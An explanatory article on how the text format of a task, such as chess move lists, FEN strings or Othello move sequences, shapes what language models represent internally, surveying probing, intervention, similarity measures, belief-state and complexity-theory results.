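# How the text format of a task shapes the representations a language model learns

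## Writing a task as text, and measuring what a model represents

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. It learns about a chess game, a computer program or a sum from strings of characters, and people can usually write the same situation in several ways. *Serialization* is the rule that turns a task or situation into text. This rule determines which facts appear in the text and which ones a reader, human or machine, has to work out. Researchers often study these effects in board games, because a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move and check a model against it.

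Here is one chess position, five half-moves into a common opening, written four ways:

- Standard notation: `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`
- UCI notation: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5`
- FEN: `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`
- Prose: White has played the Ruy Lopez, the bishop on b5 attacks the knight on c6, and Black is to move.

Standard notation, the kind in chess books and newspapers, gives the piece that moves and the square where it lands. `Bb5` means "bishop to b5", and pawn moves have no piece letter. The starting square is usually missing, so a reader has to consult the board to find out which bishop could have got there. Where two knights could reach the same square, the notation adds a letter or digit to tell them apart, and a plus sign marks a check. The text therefore reveals a little of the *state*, meaning the facts that determine what can happen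 next. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation comes from a protocol that connects chess engines to their user interfaces. It gives the starting and landing squares but not the piece, so `f1b5` doesn't show that a bishop moved. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of chess understanding, uses UCI because the string identifies the move without reference to the board.

Both of these are *move lists*, which record actions but not the resulting state. To find out which piece is on c6 in the UCI version, a reader has to remember that a knight starts on b8, find the move that took it to c6, and check that nothing has captured it since.

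FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) is a *state encoding*, meaning that it writes out the current state directly. It lists the board rank by rank from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. In the fifth rank, `1B2p3` stands for an empty square, a white bishop, two empty squares, a black pawn, and three empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

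A FEN string does not record the moves that led to a position. For example, 1. e4 e5 2. Bb5 Nc6 3. Nf3 produces the same FEN string as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, including the move counters. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, formally describe this as a many-to-one function from move lists to FEN strings. The loss matters for one rule, the draw by threefold repetition, because a single FEN string does not record earlier positions.

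The prose version states that the knight is attacked, which the other three leave implicit, but it omits most of the board. Someone who knows the Ruy Lopez can fill in the rest. Prose can also give the full position. For a test of chess evaluation in *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions from FEN with a template that lists every piece, the castling rights and the clocks, so the description and the FEN differ only in form.

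### From text to activations

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, and *tokenization* is the rule that cuts a string into them. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, made each square of the board one token, which turns the UCI line above into ten tokens from a vocabulary of 77. A general-purpose tokenizer cuts the same text differently. Junkin and Nathanson could not get two pretrained models to converge on FEN with their default tokenizers, which merged sequences such as `pk`, a pawn beside a king, into single tokens. Training became stable once they cut the text into single characters and also wrote out the runs of empty squares. They made both changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the merging.

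Training consists of *next-token prediction*. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss penalizes low probability on the token that actually follows:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and the weight $w_t$ is normally 1. Suppose the text so far ends in `f1` and the next token is `b5`. The loss at that position is about 0.69 if the model gives `b5` a probability of one half, and about 3.0 if it gives one twentieth. Setting a token's weight to zero removes it from the loss but keeps it in the input. Junkin and Nathanson did this when they trained a model on FEN. The prompt contained the whole board, but only the tokens of the best move counted toward the loss, so the loss never required the model to predict a square of the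 board. *Output supervision* is what the loss requires the model to predict at each position.

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and inside a transformer each token position has its own vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this picture. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it in two steps:

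$$h_i' = h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i')$$

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

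The attention is *causal*, meaning that position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The order of a text therefore limits what the model can compute at each position. In FEN, the letter for the side to move comes after all the pieces, so the vector at a piece's position in the text cannot depend on whose turn it is. In a move list, the text up to each completed move records a shorter game, and the loss trains the model to predict a plausible continuation there too.

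### Probes

An *internal representation* is information in these activations, in a form that the model's later computation can use. Researchers usually look for one with a *probe*. They run thousands of games through the model, save the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and label each vector with a fact from the true board, such as which piece stands on b5. They then train the probe to predict the label from $h$ and measure its accuracy on held-out games. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression; a nonlinear probe usually adds a hidden layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that the method flourished in 2016–2019, when researchers used it to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

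With enough capacity and data, a probe could replay the game from traces of the moves, and its accuracy would then reflect its own computation. Control tasks, which pair inputs with arbitrary labels, measure how much a probe can learn on its own. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how complex a probe should be: some researchers prefer simple probes and others the best-performing one. The choice of baseline matters even more when comparing formats. A probe that finds the bishop on b5 after a FEN string may be picking up little more than a copy of the input, whereas the same accuracy after a UCI move list means that either the model or the probe has combined several moves.

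Even a successful probe shows only that a fact can be decoded from the model, not that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. A model can also fail to output an answer that a probe can decode. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had just output a wrong answer, yet a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one in 74% of such trials, 37 times the chance rate.

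A failed probe is just as easy to over-interpret, because the model may represent the fact at another token position or in a nonlinear form, as *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) warns about its own probes. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in some models. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on Othello games, where linear probes for black and white discs did poorly but probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect.

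A probe trained on one format can give misleading results when applied unchanged to another. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), fixed probes were sensitive to changes in wording and numbering, but the drop in accuracy did not show that the information was gone, because it could have moved to a different direction in the activations. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature definition and dataset. Changing the format changes the dataset and usually the location, so a fair comparison requires training a new probe for each format and searching over layers and positions in both.

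### Interventions, similarity and behaviour

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and observing the output. This is called an *intervention*. Suppose the game above continues 3... d6 4. O-O. The knight on c6 now stands between the white bishop and the black king, so it cannot legally move. A researcher could edit the residual stream along the direction a probe uses to detect the bishop on b5, until the probe no longer detects it, and then measure the probability of `c6` as the next starting square. If the model uses that representation to find legal moves, the probability should rise. Other interventions include ablation, which switches components off, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, inserting activations saved from a prompt about the capital of France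 into a run on a prompt about Germany makes the model answer "Paris".

Interventions give the best evidence that a model uses a representation, but they have weaknesses. Networks store many features in overlapping sets of neurons, so an edit aimed at the bishop may disturb something else. An edit can also change the output simply because it produces activations unlike any the model normally has. If the output doesn't change, the model may hold the same fact in a second place. A good probe also doesn't identify the direction to edit. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods of finding directions for types of medical error produced geometrically different directions with almost the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5% on a three-way classification.

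Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without a list of facts to look for. One runs the same $n$ situations through both and stacks the resulting vectors into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per situation and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors leaves it unchanged. In effect it asks whether positions that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

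A high score does not identify which facts the models share. The directions with the most variance dominate the score, so a fact encoded in a low-variance direction can be present in one model and absent from the other with little effect on the result. A low score between a FEN model and a UCI model is also ambiguous, because the vectors carry surface features of the text, such as which token came last. The tokens of the two strings have no natural pairing, so the researcher has to choose one, such as the last token of each.

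Behavioural tests need no access to activations. Toshniwal and colleagues give a model part of a chess game followed by the starting square of the next move. After `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1`, the legal completions are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 suggests that the model is not treating the piece on f1 as a bishop, and g2 suggests that it is not tracking the white pawn on g2. The test depends on the notation, because the corresponding prompt in standard notation is `B`, which could mean either bishop once White's d-pawn has moved.

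A model's behaviour has several causes, however. A model trained on real games favours good moves over merely legal ones, and in a well-known opening it may be repeating memorized text. Hu and colleagues asked six commercial models to evaluate 500 positions, once from FEN and once from the equivalent prose. The two scores differed by no more than three pawns' worth in 54% of positions for Grok 4.1 Fast, the lowest share, and 97% for GPT-5.1, the highest. Missing information cannot explain the disagreement, but each model evaluated each text only once, so some of it may be variation between repeated calls. Matching scores would not show that a model represents the two texts the same way internally.

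### Three things a format can change

A format can change what the model must compute for itself. Junkin and Nathanson offer the intuition that a model trained on move lists learns two functions, one that rebuilds the board and one that chooses a move from it, while a model trained on FEN needs only the second. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved part of this in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They showed that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the board through UCI move sequences of every length. They add that standard chess notation may make the task easier.

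A format can also change what the loss trains the model to predict. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted piece letters into some training moves, so that `g1f3` became `N g1 f3`. These letters are *state tokens*, which name part of the current state. With them, the loss covers the kind of piece about to move as well as the squares. But each letter is also input for every later position, so the model has to do less computation to track that piece. Setting the loss weight of the state tokens to zero while leaving them in the text would separate the effect on the training objective from the effect on the computation. Experiments with numbers can make a similar separation by varying the tokenization of the input and output independently.

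Finally, a format can change *legibility*, which is how reliably an overseer can recover a given fact from the model's activations or its text. After training with piece letters, the prompt `N` makes the model name a square for a knight. A model trained on plain UCI might track its knights equally well, but there would be no such prompt. Legibility can therefore improve without any change in what the model represents. A richer representation may also be harder to find with the available probe.

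Many experiments change more than one of these at once. Writing the full board into the training text after every move gives the model the state as input, trains it to predict the state, and creates fixed places to look for the state, either with a probe or by reading the text. If probe accuracy then rises, we can't tell which of the three was responsible. Comparisons on already trained models are also confounded by familiarity. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports markedly better chess performance with standard notation than with UCI, and suggests a plausible reason, which is that standard notation was far more common in the models' pretraining data. Training from scratch on equal amounts of each notation rules out that explanation, but it means using much smaller models.

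## Theory: which distinctions a text format forces a model to keep

A language model gains nothing from representing a fact that never improves its predictions. The format of the training text determines which facts improve them, so in principle it determines which facts a well-trained model has to keep. Dalla Riva (2026) made this precise in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, with a theorem about how much worse a model's predictions become when it treats two situations as one.

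### The cost of merging two states

The theorem assumes a finite set of world states, where state $w$ has probability $\pi(w)$. In a context $c$, the next token follows a distribution $P_w(\cdot \mid c)$ that may depend on the state. An *encoding* $p$ gives every state a code and merges two states when it gives them the same code. The predictor receives the context and the code, but not the state.

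When several states share a code, the best prediction is the average of their next-token distributions, weighted by how likely each state is. This average matches none of them exactly unless they all agree. The resulting loss is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) of the distributions, which is the expected number of extra bits per token from predicting with the average instead of the true distribution. Dalla Riva proved that the lowest loss any predictor can reach with encoding $p$ is

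$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x \, \mathrm{JS}\big(\{P_w(\cdot \mid c) : p(w) = x\}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the next token $Y$ given the context $C$ and the state $W$, which is the loss that remains even for a predictor that is given the state. The second term is the loss added by merging states, averaged over training contexts, where $\pi_x$ is the total probability of the states with code $x$. Since JS is zero only for identical distributions, merging adds no loss only if the merged states give the same next-token distribution in almost every training context.

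Suppose two equally likely states give the token `a` probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the token `b` the rest. A predictor that merges them minimizes its loss by giving `a` a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.881 bits. Knowing the state would reduce the average loss to 0.735 bits, so merging increases the loss by about 0.147 bits wherever the states differ in this way. If such contexts make up 1% of the text and the states agree everywhere else, the increase is only 0.0015 bits per token.

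State tokens, which name the current state, can be added to the text without changing the world it describes. A predictor that has merged the two states has to guess between two equally likely names at each state token, which adds one bit to its loss. If 15% of positions carry a state token, merging the states adds an average of 0.15 bits of loss per position, about a hundred times as much as without the tokens.

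Similarly, suppose White has already castled in a chess game and has a pawn on b2. A rook on a1 and a queen on a1 have the same legal moves while the pawn blocks the queen's diagonal. In UCI records of random legal moves, confusing the two pieces doesn't increase a model's loss until the pawn advances or the piece leaves the corner. In standard notation, it increases the loss as soon as the piece moves, because the move starts with `R` or `Q`. The size of the increase also depends on output supervision, since a state token with zero weight adds nothing to the loss itself, however often it appears.

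A small penalty matters if something else favours merging. Dalla Riva models this with a charge of $\beta$ for every bit of entropy in the encoding. Keeping two groups of states apart is then worthwhile only if

$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{JS}] > \beta \, h(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the first group's share of their joint probability and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with that probability. For two equally likely states $h$ is one bit, so in the example a model would keep them apart only for $\beta$ below 0.0015 in the original text, but for any $\beta$ below 0.15 in the text with state tokens. The distinctions that help prediction least are the first to go. Dalla Riva offers $\beta$ as a simple model of a preference for simplicity, and does not derive it from how networks actually train.

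Dalla Riva also trained very small transformers on Lisp, a programming language whose code consists of nested brackets. Some models trained on code without any brackets, others on mixtures with a growing share of intact code. Dalla Riva then measured how much more predictable intact code was for each model than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 for models trained without brackets, 0.46 when 10% of the code had them, and 0.78 when all of it did. The training text didn't label code as balanced or unbalanced, so the models learned about balance from prediction alone. This fits the theorem, but it isn't a demanding test, because a model trained without brackets could hardly have done better. A second experiment added a summary token for balanced or unbalanced code. The loss on that token fell from 25.6 to 0.19 as the labelled share rose from none to all, though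 much of that fall must come from learning that the token exists.

The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss rather than what training finds, which limits how it applies to the experiments on format. Gradient descent may never remove a penalty of 0.0015 bits, and a model may also keep distinctions that do not lower its loss on the training text.

Dalla Riva also defines the encoding by behaviour, as the set of states between which the model's predictions differ, rather than as a vector inside the network. A transformer can distinguish two states without storing the difference, because attention gives it access to every earlier token. A chess model could leave the bishop's location unrepresented for most of a game and recompute it from the move list at the one position where the prediction depends on it. A model with optimal loss must be able to distinguish the two boards, but a probe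 at a given layer and position may still not detect the difference.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the state and the context are independent, so the context can't reveal the state. In a real chess game, however, the earlier moves determine the board. Dalla Riva deals with this by dividing the text into evidence about the state and a context that tests for it. For real training text, the figure of one bit per state token is an upper limit, because the model can copy an earlier state token if it is still in view and the state has not changed since.

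### Belief states in the residual stream

Text often leaves the hidden state uncertain. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the text so far, and it contains all the information in the text that helps predict what comes next. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states.

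They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After reading `01`, the reader can be sure that a random bit comes next. After `10`, the reader is evenly split between a state that emits 0 and one that emits 1. The next token is 0 with probability one half in both cases, but the two belief states differ, and so do the longer futures. If $\eta$ is the belief as a row vector and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the belief after reading $x$ is

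$$\eta' = \frac{\eta \, T^{(x)}}{\eta \, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its output and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief. The fractal appeared in the projected activations and became sharper during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

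A second process emits two random bits and then a third determined by them. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The belief geometry appeared in the layers taken together but not in the final layer alone. Distances between the representations closely followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and only loosely followed distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model had kept information that it needed for later tokens, and dropped it before the output when the next token did not depend on it. Changing the notation changes which facts the next token depends on, so it could change which layers represent a fact without changing whether the model represents it.

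### Changing the task and changing what is written

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) kept the notation fixed and changed the task. Their text records the left, right, up and down moves of a walker on a grid, who has to reach an endpoint after exactly 20 steps. In one variant the walker returns to the start, in another there are two possible endpoints, and in a third there are obstacles. They trained separate transformers on each variant and compared the activations.

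After the attention step, the representations were very similar. Linear CKA was 0.95–0.97 between the well-trained variants, and at least 0.72 even in comparisons with a one-layer model of the obstacle course. The representations diverged after the MLP. For example, the similarity between the returning walker and the one-layer obstacle model fell from 0.82 to 0.43. Attention had produced something like a shared map, which the MLP turned into predictions for each task.

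To compute the map, the attention head gives nearly equal weight to every earlier move. Opposite moves have opposite vectors, so the average gives the walker's mean displacement. A separate component tracks elapsed time. The model therefore recomputes the position from the whole move list at every token. The activations also distinguish three squares that the obstacles leave with identical next moves but different futures, which is more than predicting the next step requires. Recurrent networks, which carry a state vector from one token to the next, reached the same loss. Probes could find the position in them too, but it was mixed with other information.

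However, all the variants used the same four moves, so the shared map could come from the shared notation as much as from the shared grid. A version that wrote the walker's coordinates after each move would help separate the two. With coordinates in the text, the model would not need to average the moves.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) changed what the text records about agents that react to each other's actions, each with its own hidden state. In general, the number of dimensions needed for a joint belief about the agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. They proved that if the text records every agent's actions and the initial beliefs are independent, the beliefs stay independent, so a model can track each agent separately. In one of their setups, tracking five agents separately takes 40 dimensions instead of 59,048. With three or more agents,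 the effective dimension of the trained models' final layer matched that of the separate beliefs to within one component.

These representations also affect the output. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Some other processes were harder to steer.

They then left one agent's actions out of the text. For the process they used, this raised the optimal belief state from 8 dimensions to about 22, because uncertainty about one agent becomes tied to uncertainty about the other when those actions are missing. In the trained models, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer also rose, from 16 to 27 on average, and it rose in all ten comparisons between models of the same process.

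This is the most direct evidence from the belief-state experiments that format matters, but it changes two things at once, since the omitted actions disappear from both the input and the prediction targets. A UCI move list is also a different case because it determines the board completely, so a model has to compute the board state but has no uncertainty about it to track.

### Why notation can make a board hard to track

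A walker's position is the sum of its moves, so their order doesn't matter and one round of averaging is enough to compute it. In chess, the state of the board depends on the order of the moves, and this dependence is the source of the limit that Merrill and colleagues proved for fixed-depth transformers.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is. The problems it can solve fall in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of constant depth can solve. Tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is complete for a class called NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no fixed-depth transformer can track the objects through every series.

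Merrill and colleagues showed that tracking a chessboard is at least as hard as tracking objects through a series of swaps, by translating each swap into chess moves. The board starts with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays `a8a7`, `c8c6`, `a7c7`, `c6a6`, `c7c8` and `a6a8`, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Every other swap has a similar fixed sequence of moves. A model that could always report the rook's final square could therefore also solve the swapping problem.

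The proof depends on the notation at the step that translates swaps into chess moves. The string `a8a7` is the same whether the rook or a queen stands on a8, so one can write out the moves for a long series of swaps without knowing where any piece is. In standard notation the same move is `Ra7` or `Qa7`, so the writer must already have tracked the pieces. A reader could then find the rook by looking for Black's last move that begins with `R`. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to standard notation, but this does not show that standard notation is easy in general.

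Merrill and colleagues note that a story can also encode the hard swapping problem by describing people trading coins without saying which coin changes hands, but that the format of an earlier dataset for tracking objects cannot encode it.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba process text step by step, but Merrill and colleagues proved that they have the same limit as transformers. An ordinary recurrent network avoids it by applying a nonlinear update to its state at every token. In experiments, the models had to multiply a sequence of elements from a mathematical group, which amounts to tracking a state with 60 possible values. A one-layer recurrent network succeeded at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences whenever the order of the elements mattered. This was true even for a group where the theory does not rule out a fixed-depth solution,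 so part of the difficulty may be in learning the solution.

In these experiments, the models were trained to predict the correct state at every step, so the penalty for ignoring the state was as large as it could be. Depth still limited the models because the correct states were targets, not input. If the text itself contains the state after every move, the model can apply a single update to the last written state instead of computing the state from all the earlier moves.

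The proof covers sequences of unlimited length, but real chess games are short enough that a deep model may track most of them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from ten million games, tests how well models do this from UCI notation, with no board in the input.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, format should matter less and less, because text and images are both projections of the same world. One could add that a move list and a board description are too.

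Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large models from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world of discrete events. A *contrastive* learner, which learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs, ends up with vectors whose dot products equal, up to a constant,

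$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict. If each event has exactly one description in each format, and no two events share a description, then changing the format only relabels the events. The probabilities stay the same, so learners trained on either format arrive at the same similarities.

Chess notation does not meet this condition. FEN discards the history of the game. A whole game can be converted between standard notation and UCI, but a move on its own cannot, because each notation omits something the other records. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover descriptions that lose information. They suggest that the information shared between the two inputs then limits how similar the representations can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed image captions produced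 closer agreement between language and vision models.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that the better a language model is, the more closely it matches better vision models in which inputs it represents as similar. They measured the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is well above chance, but they leave open whether it indicates strong alignment with some noise or large differences that remain to be explained.

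Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated representations rises as the vectors get longer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they offer more chances for a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which inputs correspond and repeating the whole analysis, including the search over layers. If $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds, the corrected score is

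$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues present this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it. CKA scores for models trained on different notations therefore need a shuffled baseline, especially if the models differ in size. This objection applies less to the fall in similarity in the grid-walker study, because the vectors have the same length before and after the MLP.

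Other critics object to the philosophical claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they could not converge to the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because it is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from observed similarity, and calls for an account of representation based on how a system uses representations.

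Under Dalla Riva's theorem, if two formats separate the same states, then two models, one trained on each, must merge exactly the same states when they reach the lowest possible loss with the simplest possible encoding. The theorem does not fix the distances between the states they keep distinct, so a probe trained on one model may fail on the other even though both distinguish the same boards. If a format never separates two states, training on it does not push a model of any size to distinguish them. The argument from many tasks then applies only if other text in the training data separates them. That is much more likely for a general-purpose language model than for a small one trained on a single notation.

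## Models trained only on move lists

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model trained only on move lists represents the board internally. It used Othello, whose board is hard to reconstruct from its moves. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore alter squares far from the one it names, and a disc may change colour many times.

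The text gives only the squares, as in `C5 C4 D3`. It does not show who made each move or which discs changed colour. Li and colleagues used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for every square where a player can place a disc, and trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they trained the model without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games.

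Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong on the untrained network, so the probes were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that cannot occur in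 a legal game, where the model could not have memorized the right moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because their labels marked each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% using the black and white labels.

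A little algebra shows why the choice matters so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc's absolute colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

$$b = m \cdot s$$

A linear probe can add multiples of $m$ and $s$ but cannot multiply $m$ by $s$. If the activations contain only $m$ and $s$, a linear probe for $b$ does little better than guessing, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The accuracy of 75% fits this account. On average about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

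Nanda had suggested in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the earlier nonlinear probe was doing this multiplication. When Nanda trained one black-and-white probe on Black's turns and another on White's, both worked, and their directions were almost exact opposites. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board more simply, by adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer instead of running gradient descent. After these edits, the model's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average.

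Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same representation in models they trained themselves, and attributed it to the format and the rules. The moves carry no colour label, but the players alternate unless one of them has no legal move, so the length of the text nearly always determines whose turn it is. A move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. A model that represents "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply one rule on every turn, while a model that represents black and white would need to combine each colour with the turn. In terms of Dalla Riva's theorem, representing absolute colour cannot lower the loss once the model represents relative colour.

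Alternation also makes relative colour easy to compute. An attention head can select one player's moves by attending to every second token, and Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found heads that do this.

Nobody appears to have tested the explanation by training otherwise identical Othello models with and without colour labels. The closest evidence comes from chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models also worked for "mine" and "yours" but failed for white and black. Those models were trained on PGN (Portable Game Notation), the usual file format for chess games, which puts a number and a full stop before each of White's moves. Marking the turn in the text was evidently not enough to produce a linear representation of absolute colour.

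Colour labels in Othello might not be enough either, because legal moves would still depend only on relative colour. A stronger test would make absolute colour useful for prediction, for example by adding state tokens that name the colour of a chosen disc.

### Chess games and player skill

Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games, but its board was harder to recover, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. The cause could be the strategic play or the much smaller dataset. Karvonen (2024) suspected the dataset's size and, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models read PGN one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the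 chess engine Stockfish.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in this model, against 74.7% in an untrained network. Karvonen used the labels "mine" and "yours" but trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves. "Mine" therefore always means the same colour for a given probe, so we can't tell from this accuracy whether "mine" and "yours" suit the model better than "White" and "Black".

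Karvonen then deleted a piece that the model was about to move from the model's representation of the board, by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece from the activations and leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made the probe's reading of nearby pawns less clear, so it affected more than the deleted piece.

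The model also represented the players' skill, which is neither on the board nor in the text. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill improves prediction. Adding a "high skill" vector raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Random games involve no skill, so training on them would not reward a model for learning to estimate it, even with the same notation.

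### Seven language models on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the Othello work to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They compared the models' internal features with one another rather than probing individual squares, and matched them without labelled examples at up to 99% accuracy. They conclude that the models learn the layout of the board, and that the results are considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies provided.

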